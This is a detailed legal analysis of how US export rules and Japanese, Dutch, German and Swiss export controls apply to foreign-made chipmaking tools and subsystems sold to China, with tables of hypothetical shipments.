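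This limit matters a great deal for subsystems, since many are EAR99 or have an ECCN in another category. But the lists do include some parts. BIS says the Footnote 5 rule covers certain "specially designed" parts, components and accessories as well as complete equipment. The equipment rule is less clear, because its list refers to particular paragraphs of 3B001 that describe machines, while the words "specially designed" are in the heading of the entry. But a remark in BIS's January 2025 rule describes components and accessories "specially designed" for a certain lithography machine as already falling under that machine's paragraph. If the same reasoning applies to other machines, a component made only for a 3B001 etch tool would be on the short list along with the tool.

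A Swiss or German supplier therefore has to apply the American "specially designed" test to its own product, even if it has never bought anything from the United States.

### The Japanese tool and three of its parts

The table below shows how the rules apply to the Japanese etch tool and to several parts shipped to China on their own. It assumes all the chips come from a Taiwanese plant that used American machines, and that no other ground for US jurisdiction applies.

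| Foreign-made item | Subject to the EAR if sold to an unlisted factory making only older chips? | Subject to the EAR if sold to a Footnote 5 entity? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese etch tool in 3B001 | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese etch tool in 3B991 | No | Yes |
| Swiss valve with a controller board, made only for 3B001 etch tools | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss valve with a controller board, in 3B991 | No | Yes |
| Swiss valve with a controller board, in 2B999 | No | No |
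| German generator in EAR99 | No | No |
| Silicon ring in 3B991, with no electronics | No | Only under the technology or plant test |

Replacing the $400,000 of American parts does not change these results for the complete tool, because the replacement generators and flow controllers also need chips, as do the Swiss valves already in the tool. But BIS excuses most exporters in Japan from the licence requirements attached to these two rules.

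The rules can treat the Swiss valve in three ways, even with an identical circuit board, depending on what it is made or sold for. If the Swiss company sells the same model for general high-vacuum work, it may fall under 2B999, which is on neither list. If the model is only for etch tools, including older ones, it may be a 3B991 component, and selling it to a Footnote 5 entity brings it under the EAR. A version made only for a 3B001 tool is subject to the EAR when shipped to any customer in China.

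Once the 2B999 valve is built into the Japanese tool, the item to examine is the tool, which contains the valve's chip, so the valve itself doesn't have to be on either list. A Swiss company's replacement valve can therefore be outside the rules when shipped straight to China, even though the same valve is a reason the Japanese toolmaker's machine is subject to the EAR.

Suppose the Swiss company ships a 3B991 valve to Japan knowing that the toolmaker will put it into a machine for a Footnote 5 entity. The valve is then subject to the EAR on its way from Switzerland to Japan, before it goes to China. The 2B999 valve isn't, even if the Swiss company knows the same thing.

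The German generator is the clearest example of a part outside both rules. Suppose its maker sells the same model for etch tools and for an EAR99 machine that coats window glass. If this makes the generator EAR99 under the "specially designed" test, neither rule applies when it is shipped to a Footnote 5 entity, even if it contains fifty chips made on American machines. A catalogue that calls the generator a general industrial product isn't enough to show that it is EAR99.

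An American company would need a licence to sell the same buyer an equivalent EAR99 generator, but the new rules don't stop a German company from making the sale instead. If the German generator were classified as 3B991, the same chips would bring it under the EAR.

The German company should still check which footnote the buyer has. The rules for Footnote 1 and Footnote 4 entities apply whatever the product's classification, so they can cover even an EAR99 generator. They depend on whether the company used specified US technology, or essential equipment derived from it, to make the generator, not on what the generator contains. Hamamoto cites a $300 million settlement over hard disk drives as an example of an ordinary product falling under this sort of rule.

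The silicon ring has no chip, so Red Flag 26 doesn't apply. If the ring fits only the advanced 3B001 tool, it may not be on either list, since the heading of 3B001 omits simple parts. If it is a 3B991 part, it could still come under the Footnote 5 rule if its maker worked from specified American drawings, or if the machine that grew the silicon is a direct product of specified US technology. A ceramic chuck without chips could also come under US law through its drawings or the machine that made it. A chuck made only for the 3B001 tool would be on the short list, so either link would matter for every customer in China.

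### Whether a controller chip is enough of a connection

BIS introduced the rules because it found that Chinese organisations of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on US technology, either because toolmakers had used that technology to build them or because the tools contained chips made with it. BIS argued that American versions of these tools already faced restrictions when sent to advanced factories in China, and that a foreign version should face controls too if its maker used US technology directly or if it contained "a critical component that could not have been produced without" such technology. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which makes it US policy to restrict exports that would significantly add to another country's military potential in ways that harm the United States.

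A foreign toolmaker could reply that the connection to the United States is far too weak. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, a $5 million tool can contain $1.25 million of controlled American generators and go to China without coming under the EAR, so it is hard to see why a $5 chip from Taiwan should bring the tool under US control. Only one of the many machines in the plant that made the chip may be American, and the chip may simply open and close a valve.

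The best answer to this is that price is a poor measure of dependence. A tool doesn't work without its controller chip, however cheap the chip was. It also needs its rubber seals, but plenty of companies can make seals without American machines, and BIS believes that this isn't true of chips.

Red Flag 26 rests on BIS's presumption that chip plants commonly use US tools, but this doesn't quite establish that they couldn't make a simple controller chip without them. The case that plants depend on US tools is strong for the most advanced chips. For an older type of chip in a valve, a plant might be able to use Japanese or European machines instead, though this would take extra money and time. The regulation treats both cases the same, because it requires only that the equipment be essential to production in the plant that made the chip.

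Another objection is that almost every modern machine contains a chip of this kind, so the United States could claim authority over foreign cars and washing machines on the same reasoning. BIS replies that it has limited the rules to particular equipment, destinations and buyers. This is a good answer to the fear that the rules will spread to everything electronic, but it also shows how little the chip contributes to the case for control. The reasons for restricting an advanced etch tool are what it can do and who wants it, and they would still apply if its controllers ran without chips. The chip mainly gives BIS a legal basis for acting on those reasons when the tool comes from abroad.

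A more practical argument for the contents test is that it protects American suppliers better than a lower de minimis threshold would. The de minimis rule rewards toolmakers for replacing American subsystems with foreign ones. Under the contents test, replacing an American generator with a German one achieves little, because both contain chips and the presumption applies to both. The test does create a smaller incentive to find controller chips from plants that use no US technology. Such chips are probably rare today, but if Chinese plants manage to make them entirely on Chinese machines, foreign toolmakers will have a reason to buy from those plants rather than from plants in Taiwan.

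BIS estimated that the December 2024 rule as a whole, including its new controls on memory chips, would add only about 75 licence applications a year. The number is presumably small partly because the rules excuse exporters in several countries where the leading foreign toolmakers are based. Those exporters' tools remain subject to the EAR under these rules, so BIS could impose a licence requirement by withdrawing the exclusion, without first having to find a new basis for jurisdiction.

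## Which exporters the US rules excuse: Swiss, German and Japanese suppliers

Suppose a Swiss company makes a valve that it sells only for use in an advanced 3B001 etch tool. The valve's circuit board contains a chip, so the valve is presumably subject to the EAR whenever the company ships it to China. The company needs no US licence to ship the valve from Switzerland to an unlisted factory there that makes only older chips, but it generally needs one to ship an identical valve to the same factory from a plant in Malaysia.

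BIS wrote these exclusions in December 2024, together with the rules that put such valves under the EAR. For the most advanced tools and their parts, the exclusions depend mainly on where the exporter is located. For sales to Footnote 5 entities, they depend on the country of shipment and often also on where the exporter is headquartered.

### The countries in Supplement No. 4

The exclusions rely on a list of 33 countries, which BIS publishes as Supplement No. 4 to part 742 of the EAR.

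| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| European Union members (25) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| Others (8) | Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

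The list includes Switzerland, Germany and Japan. It omits South Korea, Taiwan and Israel, which have their own toolmakers, and Singapore and Malaysia, which matter mostly because foreign companies have factories there. It also omits the United States, as expected for a list about goods exported from other countries. But BIS also uses the list to sort companies by headquarters, so the omission affects American companies.

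BIS explained that the governments on the list belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the equipment it is worried about. One such regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods. A government with that authority may still leave a valve uncontrolled, and an exporter in Switzerland doesn't have to show that Swiss law restricts its product. South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership alone can't explain why Switzerland is on the list and South Korea isn't.

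Liechtenstein is in a customs union with Switzerland but is not on the list of excluded countries. The Swiss company Inficon makes vacuum gauges there, though many gauges fall outside the equipment rules. A company that ships a controlled part from Liechtenstein should ask BIS whether it can use Switzerland's exclusion.

The list may matter more if BIS extends its controls on subsystems. BIS's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amends parts 742 and 744 of the EAR, but its summary mentions no change to the equipment exclusions. The summary names Malaysia and Singapore among five countries with a higher than normal risk that advanced chips will be diverted. Although that risk concerns chips rather than tools, it makes BIS seem less likely to add either country to Supplement No. 4 soon.

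### Advanced tools and parts: where the exporter is located

BIS's *Part 742* contains the licence requirement for goods under the equipment rule and the exclusions from it. An exporter located in a Supplement No. 4 country doesn't need a licence unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same wording appears in section 742.4 for national security and section 742.6 for regional stability, because BIS controls these goods for both reasons.

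Apart from that condition, the exclusion depends on where the exporting entity is located, not on who owns it. An American company's German subsidiary can use the exclusion for a German-made tool, and so can a South Korean company's subsidiary in Japan. But the Swiss valve company loses the exclusion when its Malaysian subsidiary is the exporter.

The same is true of the hypothetical Japanese toolmaker. It needs no US licence to ship its 3B001 etch tool from Japan to a Chinese factory that makes only older chips, as long as the tool comes under the EAR only through the December 2024 rules. If it moved final assembly to a subsidiary in Singapore, it would generally need a licence, even if the tool's design, parts and customer stayed the same.

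Exporters in other countries don't need a licence if their country has "equivalent" controls, again provided that they have no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS considers controls equivalent only if the country has the item on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States. A country that listed advanced etch tools but readily approved sales to Chinese-owned factories wouldn't qualify. Exporters can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular country qualifies.

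An exporter that can't use either exclusion may still be able to make the sale if BIS grants it a licence. BIS reviews applications under the policies in section 744.23, but decides case by case where part 744 would not require a licence. The Swiss company's Malaysian plant could therefore have a reasonable chance of getting a licence to sell a valve to an unlisted factory making older chips, though it would have to apply and wait, which the Swiss plant would not.

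The location test is less clear when a contract and the goods come from different countries. For example, a Japanese toolmaker's sales company in Singapore might sign the contract and send the invoice, while the tool ships from Osaka. Part 742 refers to the location of the entity that exports the item, so the exclusion plainly applies if the Japanese company is the exporter. If the sales company is the exporter, the toolmaker can't be sure the exclusion applies just because the tool was in Japan. The toolmaker would do well to establish which company is the exporter in the contract and shipping papers before the tool leaves.

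### Parts stored in China

The exclusion for advanced tools and parts covers exports and reexports by a company in a listed country. It doesn't mention transfers within China, which the licence requirement also covers. This is a problem for subsystem suppliers, who often keep spares near chip factories because a factory with a broken valve needs a new one within hours.

BIS explained that a transfer within a country means a change in the end user or end use. If a toolmaker sends a machine to a Shanghai warehouse for a particular factory, later moving it from the warehouse to that factory isn't a transfer, because the factory was always the intended end user. The same reasoning should apply to a spare valve that a Swiss company sends to Shanghai for a named customer.

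The Swiss company can use the exclusion when it exports a valve to Shanghai for general stock. But if its Chinese subsidiary later sells the valve to a factory that nobody had in mind at the time of export, that sale looks like a transfer to a new end user. The subsidiary would then need a US licence if the valve was made only for a 3B001 etch tool. Shipping directly from Switzerland after the customer orders would be slower but would keep the exclusion.

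Chinese factories have a similar problem when they resell machines. A factory may have received a Japanese etch tool without a US licence because the exporter was in Japan. The exclusion applies to the exporter, not the machine, so if the factory sells the tool to another Chinese company, the buyer can't rely on the original sale having needed no licence.

### Sales to Footnote 5 entities

Section 744.11, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, sets the licence requirements for goods under the Footnote 5 rule. In the December 2024 text, these requirements depend on both the country of shipment and where the exporter or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

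| Country of shipment | Headquarters | Foreign-made goods that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A Supplement No. 4 country | Anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country | None |
| A Supplement No. 4 country | Macau or a D:5 country | 3B993 only |
| Argentina, India, South Korea or Turkey | Anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country | 3B993, unless the country of shipment has equivalent controls |
| Any other country, such as Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | A Supplement No. 4 country | 3B993 only |
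| Any other country | Outside the Supplement No. 4 countries, including the United States | All the equipment and components that the rule covers |

Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey have their own row because they belong to Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners, but are not in Supplement No. 4. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are in Group A:6, so BIS treats shipments from them like shipments from Malaysia.

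BIS treats 3B993 more strictly than the other entries, probably because it includes equipment that used to be in 3B001. BIS seems to have wanted some control over these goods whenever it couldn't count on a partner government to restrict them. Swiss export law applies to goods leaving Switzerland, but it may not apply to goods that a Swiss-owned plant sends from Malaysia to China. BIS excuses such a shipment if it contains a 3B991 valve, but not if it contains a 3B993 valve.

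Whether a supplier needs a licence may therefore depend on which of the two entries its valve falls under. If the valve fits only 3B993 etch tools, it may be a "specially designed" component under that entry, and a Swiss-owned plant in Malaysia would then need a licence to send it to a Footnote 5 entity. If the same model also goes into a 3B991 tool that is in production, the third release in the "specially designed" definition can take it out of 3B993. The plant could then sell it to the same buyer without a licence, provided the valve is controlled only under 3B991.

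Read literally, the full licence requirement could apply to a Swiss group's Malaysian subsidiary. For shipments from countries such as Malaysia, the requirement applies to an entity that "is headquartered or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" outside the Supplement No. 4 countries. The subsidiary's parent is Swiss, but the subsidiary itself is probably a Malaysian company with its head office in Malaysia.

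That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section. The next paragraph requires a licence for 3B993 goods when the exporter or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a Supplement No. 4 country. If a Swiss-owned Malaysian subsidiary already needed a licence for everything, including 3B993 goods, mentioning its parent there would serve little purpose. And the test in the paragraph on transfers within China depends only on the ultimate parent. BIS more likely meant to treat the Malaysian subsidiary as Swiss, though a company with regular sales to Footnote 5 entities might want written confirmation.

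### Eight possible shipments

The table below shows how these tests apply to shipments to China. In the first two columns of answers, the buyer is a hypothetical toolmaker with the Footnote 5 mark. In the last column, the buyer is an unlisted factory that makes only older chips. All the parts are foreign-made, fit a listed description and come under the EAR only through the December 2024 rules. Malaysia and Singapore are assumed to have no equivalent controls.

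| Exporter | 3B991 part for a Footnote 5 toolmaker | 3B993 part for a Footnote 5 toolmaker | Part made only for a 3B001 etch tool, for an unlisted factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss company, from Switzerland | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Swiss company, from Malaysia | No licence, on the better reading | Licence | Licence |
| German company, from Germany | No licence | No licence | No licence |
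| Japanese company, from Singapore | No licence, on the better reading | Licence | Licence |
| US company, from Malaysia | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| US company, from Germany | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | No licence | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Chinese-owned company, from Germany | No licence | Licence | Licence |

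EAR99 generators and 2B999 valves are outside both rules, so the exporter's location and headquarters don't matter for them.

The result for the Chinese-owned company is odd. BIS denies such a company the exclusion for the most advanced tools, but if it ships from Germany to a Footnote 5 entity, section 744.11 requires a licence only for 3B993 goods. A Chinese group that bought a German valve maker could therefore keep supplying 3B991 valves from Germany to a Footnote 5 factory without a licence under this section. If the group moved production to Malaysia, it would need a licence for those valves. Perhaps BIS thought 3B991 parts leaving Germany were not worth controlling, or that the German government could deal with them.

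Shipping a 3B993 valve from Malaysia through Switzerland doesn't avoid the licence requirement either. If the Malaysian plant knows that the valve is for a Footnote 5 entity, the plant needs a licence to send it to Switzerland. Making the valve in Switzerland would avoid the requirement, but moving production is a much bigger decision than changing a shipping route.

### American and Swiss plants in Malaysia

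An American-owned plant in Malaysia faces stricter treatment than a Swiss-owned one. VAT, the Swiss valve maker, and Advanced Energy, the American generator maker, both have factories in Penang. If each made a 3B991 component there and sold it to a Footnote 5 chip factory, Advanced Energy would need a US licence and VAT, on the better reading of the rules, would not, even if both components contained the same controller chip.

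The difference applies only to sales from countries outside Country Group A:5 to Footnote 5 entities. For a component made only for a 3B001 etch tool, both plants would need a licence for any customer in China, because that test depends on location. If both companies made their parts in Germany, neither would need a licence under these two rules, though American staff and companies would still have to consider the separate limits on US persons.

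There is a fair argument for treating American companies more strictly. An American company already needs a licence to send its US-made generators to a listed buyer, and BIS wouldn't want it to avoid that requirement by making them in Malaysia. Applied Materials' attempt to supply SMIC through South Korea shows that the risk is real. But the rule only partly prevents this, because the company could make 3B991 generators in Germany, or even in South Korea, and sell them to the same buyer without a licence under section 744.11. The burden therefore falls on American companies that have no plant in those countries.

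The rule also probably doesn't keep much from the buyer. If Advanced Energy can't get a licence, the chip factory can ask Trumpf for a generator from Germany. BIS partly recognises this by reviewing applications case by case, here too, when an unrestricted foreign equivalent exists, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List says otherwise. A German generator could count as such an equivalent because BIS excuses its maker. But Trumpf could deliver before BIS answers Advanced Energy's application.

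The same distinction applies to stock in China. A Swiss-owned warehouse in Shanghai needs a licence to transfer a 3B993 part to a Footnote 5 entity, but not to transfer a 3B991 part. An American-owned warehouse needs a licence for either. If the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends in January 2027, this difference between American and Swiss suppliers will affect more customers.

### Parts on their way to a Japanese toolmaker

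These rules can also affect a shipment between two countries other than China. Suppose a Footnote 5 factory orders a 3B991 etch tool from the hypothetical Japanese toolmaker. The toolmaker does not need a licence under the Footnote 5 rule to send the finished tool from Japan. It still needs generators for the tool, and it orders them from an American company's plant in Malaysia.

If the plant knows about the order from the Footnote 5 factory and the generators are in 3B991, the EAR applies to their shipment to Japan and the American company needs a licence for it, even though the toolmaker needs none to send the generators on inside the tool. A Swiss-owned plant in Malaysia could supply 3B991 valves for the same machine without a licence, and a German company could send 3B991 generators from Germany without one.

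The result depends on what the plant knows about the toolmaker's customer. A toolmaker that buys from American plants outside Country Group A:5 therefore has a reason to say less about its customers, although the supplier must not ignore what it learns. For its most sensitive customers, the toolmaker may prefer a European or Japanese supplier.

### Sales that still need a licence

The exclusion for advanced tools and parts applies only when the item comes under the EAR through the equipment rule or the matching zero de minimis threshold. An American-made component doesn't qualify because of its origin, even if a Swiss company owns it and ships it from Zurich. A Japanese tool with more than 25 per cent controlled US content doesn't qualify either.

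The exclusion does not cover products from the foreign suppliers' own factories in the United States. The instruments Inficon makes in Syracuse, New York, for instance, remain US-origin goods even if the company sends them to Switzerland before selling them to China. A Swiss-made valve can also lose the exclusion if its maker stores it in California and ships it to China from there, because everything in the United States is subject to the EAR.

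If the buyer is on the Entity List, even an EAR99 American gasket in a Swiss company's spare-parts kit can need a licence when the Swiss valve in the same kit doesn't. BIS has a separate licence requirement for sending 3B993 and 3B994 items to Footnote 5 entities when the items are subject to US law for a reason other than the new foreign direct product rules, such as US origin. This requirement also covers the related software and technology, which those rules leave out.

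It is less clear whether the most advanced Japanese tools are excused when the buyer is on the Entity List. The exclusion in part 742 lifts only the licence requirements "in this paragraph". Entity List requirements are in part 744, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes them as additional to the licence requirements for items on the control list. On a literal reading, a Japanese toolmaker would need a US licence to sell a 3B001 etch tool to any Chinese company whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR, with or without the Footnote 5 mark.

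The toolmaker can reasonably reply that BIS, when explaining the exclusion, wrote that commodities subject to the EAR through the equipment rule "do not require a license" when a qualifying company in a listed country exports them. BIS also said it had generally kept the Footnote 5 rule from applying to those countries. It would be strange to excuse Japan from the equipment rule and then require a licence for sales to many of the largest Chinese buyers, which are on the Entity List.

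But the explanation appears in a discussion of part 742, and BIS wrote an exclusion for listed buyers where it wanted one. Section 744.11 specifies which exporters need a licence for goods under the Footnote 5 rule, and those paragraphs would have no purpose if every exporter needed one anyway. The section has no similar paragraphs for goods under the equipment rule. A Japanese exporter can therefore be more certain about selling a 3B991 tool to a Footnote 5 factory than about selling it a 3B001 tool.

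Suppliers also need to check section 744.23 separately, because the exclusion in part 742 doesn't lift restrictions based on what a factory makes. A Swiss supplier that sells valves for older etch tools may never have to deal with these rules. But one that sells a listed Chinese factory a valve made only for an advanced tool shouldn't rely on its Swiss address alone, and would be sensible to ask BIS before shipping.

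## What Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland control themselves

A supplier in Osaka or Zurich that BIS exempts from needing a US licence still has to follow its own country's export law. Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland all control certain chipmaking machines and some of the parts made for them. But none of them has a general rule against helping China build chipmaking machines, so most standard subsystems can go to a Chinese toolmaker without a licence.

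| Country | Main legal basis | Parts of listed machines | When unlisted goods need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Parts and accessories that have no other use | Certain weapons-related uses and buyers |
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation and a national order on chipmaking equipment | "Specially designed" parts and accessories for most listed machines | Certain weapons-related and military uses |
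| Germany | EU dual-use regulation and the Foreign Trade and Payments Act | "Specially designed" parts and accessories for most listed machines | As in the Netherlands; the government can also stop individual deals |
| Switzerland | Goods Control Act and Goods Control Ordinance | Much the same as the EU list | Uses connected with weapons of mass destruction |

### Japan's equipment list

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get permission for goods and technology that could endanger international peace and security. A cabinet order names the broad categories, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the technical specifications in an ordinance. METI added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to the ordinance, effective 23 July 2023. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*,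 lists eleven for depositing films, four for lithography, three for cleaning wafers, three for etching them, one for heating them and one for inspection.

The ordinance doesn't mention China. However, exports to China need individual permission from METI, while a simpler procedure applies to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

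METI adjusted some of the thresholds in September 2024 and made a much larger change on 28 May 2025. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), a briefing on that change, lists newly controlled kinds of etch, deposition, annealing, cleaning and inspection equipment. One new entry covers etch tools with at least two independent radio-frequency power supplies and two independent gas supplies, if they also have certain functions for exposing the vertical connections through a wafer.

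The same change widened an existing entry for tools that etch straight down. Before May 2025, the entry covered such a tool only if it had a gas valve that switched in under 300 milliseconds and a chuck with at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones. The thresholds are now 500 milliseconds and ten zones, the same as in the US entry 3B993.

The effect isn't the same, however, and Japan's control can be stricter. Suppose the hypothetical Japanese etch tool has a pulsed generator, a valve that switches in 400 milliseconds and a chuck with 12 zones. If the tool falls under 3B993, its classification alone doesn't trigger a US licence requirement for China. But Japanese law requires METI's permission to export it to any Chinese customer, even one that makes only older chips.

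### Japanese parts, software and repairs

Japan's equipment entry, item 7(16) of the export control order, also covers parts and accessories. CISTEC (2026), a guide from Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Controls, reproduces the wording as of April 2026. But METI's *輸出貿易管理令の運用について* (2024), the official notice on how to read the order, excludes parts and accessories that can be used for other purposes.

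For a subsystem maker, this exclusion matters more than the list of machines. If a Japanese company sells the same vacuum valve for listed etch tools and for lens-coating machines, the valve falls outside the entry because it has another use. The third release in the American "specially designed" test has a similar effect, but the Japanese exporter only has to show that the part can serve another purpose.

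The notice doesn't define how different the other purpose has to be. A generator that works in both a listed etch tool and an older, unlisted one arguably has another use, but both machines etch wafers. A company relying on this reading would do well to ask METI first.

A part made only for a listed machine needs permission, even as a spare. Software can need permission too, since METI also added provisions on programs designed for the use of the new items, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023), a law firm's summary. A Japanese engineer who replaces a standard valve in Shanghai may therefore need no permission for the valve, but the company must separately check any software or technical information it provides during the repair.

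METI also added equipment that upgrades an immersion lithography machine, which focuses its light through a layer of water. One part of the entry covers equipment designed to raise the average number of wafers processed per hour by at least 1 per cent, which is only two more wafers on a machine that handles 200 an hour. In METI's 2025 briefing, the upgrade also had to improve the machine's precision, but under the wording in the CISTEC guide, either improvement is enough.

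### Japanese rules on uses and buyers

Goods that aren't on the list may still need permission under catch-all controls. For exports to most countries, including China, Japan's catch-all for conventional weapons used to apply only if METI notified the exporter. CISTEC Journal (2025) describes how this could be unfair, since a careful company that consulted METI about a sale might receive a notice and have to apply for permission, while a competitor that didn't ask could go ahead.

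Since October 2025 METI has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to judge for themselves whether there is a high risk that the goods will be used to develop or make conventional weapons, and to apply for a licence if there is. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), a presentation on the reform, gives machine tools, chips and drone parts as examples of such goods. METI can now also send notices about shipments to partner countries if it suspects that the goods will go on to a country of concern.

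These tests differ from the US restriction on toolmaking in China. The Japanese rules depend on a link to weapons, and a valve's link is indirect. The valve helps to build an etch tool, the tool makes chips, and some of the chips may end up in weapons. Each extra step weakens the case for requiring permission. Under section 744.23 of the EAR, BIS needs to show only that a listed item will help to build the tool.

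Japan also publishes a Foreign End User List. METI's *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました* (2025) announced the latest revision in September, which brought the list to 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before. An exporter has to apply for permission to supply a listed organisation unless the goods clearly won't contribute to weapons, and METI states that the list isn't an embargo. Showing a plainly civilian use wouldn't help a seller to a company on the US Entity List.

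### The Dutch order on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands controls chipmaking equipment in two ways. Like every EU member, it applies the EU dual-use regulation, whose Annex I lists goods that need a licence to leave the EU. Article 9 also lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power to issue the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The order was published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, and took effect on 1 September 2023.

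The Dutch government expanded the order in September 2024 and April 2025. It stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would assess each application individually and that the measure was not an export ban. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, described the 2024 change as mainly administrative, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

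The April 2025 expansion added certain machines that find defects or measure how accurately one layer of a chip lines up with the next. It also added equipment that speeds up listed lithography machines by at least 1 per cent. The Dutch government argued in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to some military applications. It said the new requirements affected very few exporters and a small share of their products.

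The current list dates from 15 November 2025, when several Dutch entries moved to the EU list. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out what remains:

- some cleaning machines and many types of deposition machine
- immersion lithography machines that align layers to within more than 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres
- upgrades that increase the output of listed lithography machines
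- certain inspection and measuring machines.

The remaining national list has no etch tools, so a Dutch supplier of parts for an etch tool has to check the EU list instead. The heading for cleaning, deposition and lithography machines includes "specially designed" parts and accessories. The heading for inspection and measuring machines has no reference to parts, so on a literal reading a spare made only for one of those machines needs no licence under the order.

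A Dutch company needs a licence to send a Chinese factory a component designed specifically for a listed deposition tool, even if the component is a spare part for a machine the factory already owns. The order doesn't require a licence for an ordinary bolt or a standard valve.

The order covers much of what a repair may involve, although it doesn't list repair work as a separate activity. For most of the listed machines, it controls the technology required for their use and software specially designed for that use. The order adopts the EU's definitions, under which "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. A Dutch engineer who changes a worn seal is unlikely to need a licence for the work itself, but a company may well need one to send a Chinese customer confidential repair instructions for a listed lithography machine.

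### Germany and the EU list

The EU regulation applies directly in Germany, where the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) issues licences. The entries that moved from the Dutch list in November 2025 therefore bind German exporters too. They include the most precise immersion lithography machines, some deposition machines, and pellicles, the thin films that protect the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The EU also added etching equipment that month.

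Parts for these machines probably remain controlled after the move. The Dutch order had covered "specially designed" parts, and the Dutch government said the EU's change did not alter the range of controlled products.

The EU regulation has no detailed definition of "specially designed", so a German company can't rely on the result of the American test. A generator that BIS would classify under 3B991 often has no EU entry, because the EU has no equivalent of that broad category for older machines. A company that isn't sure can ask BAFA for a ruling.

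Germany can add goods to its own control list under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act and its ordinance. It added quantum computers and other new technologies in July 2024, many of which have since moved to the EU list. Section 6 of the act also lets the economy ministry stop an individual transaction that threatens Germany's essential security interests, even if the goods aren't on a list. Such an order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. The ministry could in principle use this power to stop a sale of generators to a Chinese toolmaker, but it would have to identify a specific danger in that sale.

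Germany can also use the Dutch list. Under Article 10 of the EU regulation, a member state can require a licence for goods on another member's published national list if it tells the exporter that the goods may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. Without such a notice, the Dutch list has no effect on exports from Germany.

This leaves a gap between the two countries. The Dutch order does not cover transfers to other EU members (Baker McKenzie, 2023), so a Dutch company could send a part for a deposition tool to Germany without a licence, and a German company might later sell it to China without one. EU law lets the Netherlands close part of this gap by requiring a licence when the Dutch company already knows that the part will leave the EU.

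The regulation's catch-all controls are mostly about weapons. An unlisted generator can need a licence if the exporter knows that it is for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. It is doubtful whether China counts as such a country, because the EU's restriction on arms sales to China rests on a political declaration from 1989, while the regulation defines an arms embargo by reference to more formal decisions. Even if it does, a civilian toolmaker isn't a military user merely because the United States wants to restrict its industry.

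### Switzerland's Goods Control Act

Switzerland's export controls closely follow the EU's, although the country isn't a member. The Goods Control Act of 1996 gives the government the power to control exports, and the Goods Control Ordinance of 2016 contains the detailed rules and lists. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) decides on licences. The Swiss list of dual-use goods largely reproduces the EU's and uses the same codes. It covers software and technology as well as machines and their "specially designed" components.

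An EU amendment doesn't apply in Switzerland until the Swiss authorities adopt it. A company that makes valves for one type of machine should therefore check the Swiss annex in force on the day of export, especially for entries that the EU numbers in the 500s, such as 3B501. The EU uses these numbers for goods that it controls without a formal agreement in the multilateral regimes.

The act was designed mainly to carry out international agreements and the control lists that Switzerland supports. Its catch-all applies to unlisted goods for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and their delivery systems. A Swiss valve maker doesn't need a licence just because its customer builds etch tools, but if the valve is listed, SECO has to consider the customer and the likely use.

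### One valve and one generator for a Chinese toolmaker

Suppose a civilian toolmaker in China orders a stainless-steel vacuum valve and a 13.56-megahertz generator. Both are standard models that their makers also sell for coating glass, and neither supplier has reason to suspect a link to weapons. The table shows whether each supplier needs a licence from its own government, and how that depends on the part's specification.

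| Part | Japan | Netherlands | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stainless-steel valve | No | No | No | No |
| Valve above the size limit with only corrosion-resistant surfaces touching the gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard generator | No | No | No | No |
| Generator made only for a plasma deposition tool on the Japanese and Dutch lists but not the EU list | Yes | Yes | No, unless BAFA notifies the exporter | Only if the Swiss list includes the tool |

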